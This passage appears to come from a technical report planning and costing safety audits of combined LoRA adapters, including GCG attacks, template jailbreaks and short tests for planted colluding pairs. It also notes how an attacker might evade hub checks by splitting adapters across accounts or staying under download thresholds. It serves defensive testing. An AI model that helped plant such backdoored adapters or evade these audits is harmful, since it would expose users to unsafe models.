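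A tester can also save time by turning each pair into a single adapter. When two rank-16 adapters are simply added together, stacking their matrices gives one rank-32 adapter with exactly the same effect. A program such as vLLM, which applies one adapter per prompt, can then run the pair without rewriting the 16 gigabytes of base weights. Some of the adapters in *Audit Before You Merge* take up 105 megabytes each, so a stacked pair would take up 210 megabytes and 499,500 such pairs would fill about 105 terabytes. The tester can avoid storing them all by building each pair when it is needed and deleting it after the test.

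### The price of a GPU-hour

An H100 cost $2.95 an hour to rent on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B200 cost $9.52, so it saves money only if it runs the test more than 3.2 times as fast. Older or smaller cards may be better value. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists a price of $2.19 an hour for a card similar to the one Ma and colleagues used.

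Advertised GPU prices can be higher than what renters pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

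At $3 an hour, a three-minute static test costs 15 cents and a three-hour GCG run costs $9. Testing all 190 pairs would cost about $29 with the static test and about $1,700 with GCG. Testing 499,500 pairs would cost about $75,000 with the static test and about $4.5 million with GCG.

A static test could probably cost less. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open models on rented GPUs at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the GPUs are fully busy. At that price, generating the responses for one static test would cost 1 to 4 cents, not including the cost of judging them.

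### Where to spend the adaptive tests

GCG takes about 60 times as much computing as a static test, so a tester with many pairs can run the static test on all of them and GCG on a sample. Half the sample should be chosen at random rather than for the worst static results, because static results did not predict which of Ma and colleagues' merged models would break under attack.

Their template attack adds much less computing, since putting 50 requests into six wordings produces 300 responses, fewer than the static test. Sending all 400 requests once plainly and once inside the fictional frame, the most effective of the six wordings, would take about 6 minutes per pair. GCG is still worth running on a sample because it can find weaknesses that templates miss. On Phi-4-mini with the maths adapter, GCG succeeded 32% of the time and the templates 14%.

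Usage logs can shorten the list of pairs to test. In the Alibaba image logs, 68 pairs accounted for most joint use. Testing that many language-model pairs at 6 minutes each would take about 7 GPU-hours and cost about $20. The tester would have to update the list as users started combining other adapters.

### Strengths, methods and covering arrays

Each extra setting multiplies the number of tests. Suppose a tester tries three strengths for each adapter, four merging methods, and both ways of applying the result (loaded separately or written into the weights). That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 versions of every pair. For 190 pairs, the static test would take 684 GPU-hours instead of 9.5.

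Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options. One solution is a covering array, a list of tests in which every two choices from different settings appear together at least once. For the settings above, 12 tests are enough, because the two settings with the most choices, four methods and three strengths, make 12 combinations, and the same tests can cover the other choices. Testing the 190 adapter pairs would then take 114 GPU-hours and cost about $340.

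The saving depends on failures needing only one or two particular choices. That is often true of software bugs, but nobody has established it for adapters. If a pair fails only when both adapters are at full strength under TIES, the failure needs three choices, and the 12 tests cover only a third of the combinations of three choices. The tester should therefore add the settings that users choose most, along with full strength for both adapters under every method.

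Testers can also use a covering array to choose which adapters to load. In theory, 14 tests could cover every pair among 1,000 adapters in all four states: both loaded, neither loaded, and each loaded without the other. But most of those tests would load hundreds of adapters at once, and a model with that many at full strength would probably produce nonsense.

### Loading a few adapters and splitting groups that fail

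Smaller groups are more practical. One test of four adapters together can check all six pairs among them, and the tester runs the pairs separately only if the group fails. Laboratories pool blood samples in the same way when they expect few infections.

Mathematicians have found arrangements in which every pair appears in exactly one group of four. These arrangements need 825 groups for 100 adapters and 83,250 for 1,000. For 20 adapters, no exact arrangement exists, but 35 groups are enough to include every pair at least once.

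The number of tests saved depends on how many pairs fail. The table gives the expected number of tests for 100 adapters, assuming that failing pairs are distributed at random and that a group fails only if it contains a failing pair.

| Share of pairs that fail | Groups that fail | Total tests | Tests without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 855 | 4,950 |
| 1% | 48 | 1,115 | 4,950 |
| 10% | 387 | 3,144 | 4,950 |
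| 30% | 728 | 5,193 | 4,950 |

Real failures may cluster around a few adapters, so the tester should first set aside any adapter that fails alone.

Because adapters interfere with each other, a group can pass even though it contains a bad pair, or fail even though every pair in it passes. Suppose the imaginary model, which refuses while its refusal score is above zero, starts at 1.0 and a bad pair lowers the score to −0.2. If another adapter in the group adds 0.6, the score is 0.4 and the group passes despite the bad pair. If instead each of the four adapters removes 0.3, any pair leaves a score of 0.4 and passes, but all four together bring it to −0.2. Splitting this group into pairs would find nothing wrong, although the model would be unsafe for a user who loaded all four.

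The group may also damage the model's general abilities, as four sound adapters did in *Audit Before You Merge*, and a badly damaged model can look safe. Lowering the coefficients protects the model but can hide the harm. At a coefficient of 0.2, which each adapter has in an average of five, even Ma and colleagues' uncensored model raised Qwen's harmful response rate by only 7 points. With TIES, the other adapters can also override the direction of the bad pair's changes.

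Some evidence favours group tests, at least for planted pairs. The pairs in *LoRango* usually still worked when combined with four unrelated image adapters. Removing badly made adapters first would also help. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on combining image adapters, warns that a poorly trained one can dominate the rest. In its experiment, running each adapter through the model once was enough to distinguish two deliberately corrupted adapters from five clean ones.

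Before relying on group tests, a tester can include a pair of adapters with a known, harmless joint effect in several groups. If the test detects the effect in only half of those groups, it would probably miss many harmful pairs too.

### A shorter test for large effects

Testers need 400 requests to measure small effects, but a colluding pair should produce a large effect, which takes fewer requests to detect. Suppose ordinary pairs answer 5% of harmful requests and a colluding pair answers 70%. Out of 40 requests, an ordinary pair would answer about 2 and the colluding pair about 28. If the tester flags any pair that answers 10 or more, about one ordinary pair in 50,000 would trigger a false alarm, and the test would almost never miss the colluding pair.

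If the time falls in proportion to the number of requests, each test takes 18 seconds. Testing all 499,500 pairs would then take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost $7,500. That is cheaper than running the 400-request test on 83,250 groups, which would cost about $12,500, and it avoids interference from other adapters. Running the shorter test on the groups would cost only about $1,250, but would bring back the interference.

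The short test would miss a pair that answers only one kind of harmful request if the 40 requests include few of that kind. It would also miss a backdoor that needs a trigger, and most accidental failures that raise the rate by only 10 points. Testing all 166 million triples among 1,000 adapters is still too expensive, at about $2.5 million even if each takes only 18 seconds.

### What a random sample can show

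As with single adapters, testing a random sample of pairs can show roughly how common failures are. If 300 random pairs all pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. More generally, if n random pairs all pass, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. If the test detects only 80% of real failures, the upper limit for 300 pairs rises to about 1.25%. At 3 minutes per pair, testing 300 pairs takes 15 GPU-hours and costs $45.

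The same sample is almost useless for finding one planted pair. With 1,000 adapters, the chance that the sample includes it is

300/499,500 ≈ 0.06%

A tester would have to run half of all the pairs to have an even chance of finding a single harmful one. A hub can improve its odds by starting with pairs that come from the same publisher or whose descriptions recommend loading them together. But an attacker who knows this can publish the adapters from two accounts and recommend the combination elsewhere.

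The choice of pairs also determines how widely the results apply. Testing all 190 pairs among 20 adapters covers only those 20 adapters, and one bad adapter could make 19 of the pairs fail. Drawing 600 adapters at random and putting each in just one pair is a better way to learn about a whole hub.

### Three plans with costs

These plans assume a model with about 8 billion parameters and a price of $3 per GPU-hour. They also assume that running 400 requests takes 3 minutes and running GCG with 128 candidates takes 3 hours. A "double static test" sends the 400 requests twice, once plainly and once inside the fictional frame, and takes 6 minutes.

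A small team serving 20 adapters would test the base model, every adapter and every pair, using the same adapter strength and combination method as its users. It would retest the 15 most suspicious pairs on new requests, then run GCG on five of them and five random pairs. It would also run GCG on the base model and on each adapter in those ten pairs separately.

| Step | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
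| Double static test | 211 | 21 |
| Repeat on new requests | up to 36 | 4 |
| GCG | up to 31 | 93 |
| Total | | 118, or about $350 |

Having people check the judge would probably cost more than the computing. If they label 100 responses from each of the four models for each of three suspicious pairs, the 1,200 responses would take 20 hours at a minute each. If users load three adapters at a time, a double static test of all 1,140 triples would add 114 GPU-hours, or about $340.

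A hub with 1,000 adapters for one base model that is looking for planted pairs as well as accidentally unsafe ones can't rely on a random sample. It tests every adapter alone and gives every pair the 40-request test. It then runs the double static test on 2,000 pairs, which are those the 40-request test flagged and those that users or publishers most often combine.

| Step | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
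| Double static test, base and single adapters | 1,001 | 100 |
| 40-request test, every pair | 499,500 | 2,500 |
| Double static test, selected pairs | 2,000 | 200 |
| GCG on 50 pairs, their adapters and the base | up to 151 | 453 |
| Total | | about 3,250, or $9,750 |

After that, each new adapter needs a short test with each of the existing 1,000, which takes 5 GPU-hours and costs $15 in total. That is affordable for one upload, but the Hugging Face hub hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. A hub that large would probably have to limit the short test to adapters with a minimum number of downloads, and an attacker's pair could stay below that minimum for a while.

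A research study of accidental failures could test 479 pairs from Liu and colleagues' 958 Llama adapters, using each adapter only once. It could add 500 pairs from their Qwen adapters and 500 from the Mistral adapters in Lots-of-LoRAs. Testing three base models is worth the extra computing because the effect of a maths adapter in Ma and colleagues' merges depended on the base model.

The researchers would test each pair of adapters, and each adapter alone, at full and half strength. A pair would fail if its interaction effect is at least 10 points and appears again on new requests. For the budget, they assume that the first round flags one pair in ten.

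| Step | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Double static test, two strengths | 8,877 | 888 |
| Repeat flagged pairs on new requests | 447 | 45 |
| Controls for flagged pairs | 592 | 59 |
| GCG on 100 random pairs, their adapters and the bases | 303 | 909 |
| Total | | about 1,900, or $5,700 |

Each flagged pair gets four control runs, two with one adapter at greater strength and two with one adapter replaced by another. If no Llama pair failed, the failure rate among random pairs from the same pool would probably be below 0.6%. If 5% failed, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way.

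*Audit Before You Merge* points out that Liu and colleagues' filters can't detect an adapter made for another version of the base model, so the researchers should check every configuration first. If they had to discard half the Llama adapters, 239 pairs would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate if no pair failed would rise to about 1.3%. Replacing the discarded adapters could take a long time. At the 7.5% pass rate in the sample of 80 from *Audit Before You Merge*, the researchers would have to examine about 13,000 adapters to find 1,000 sound ones.
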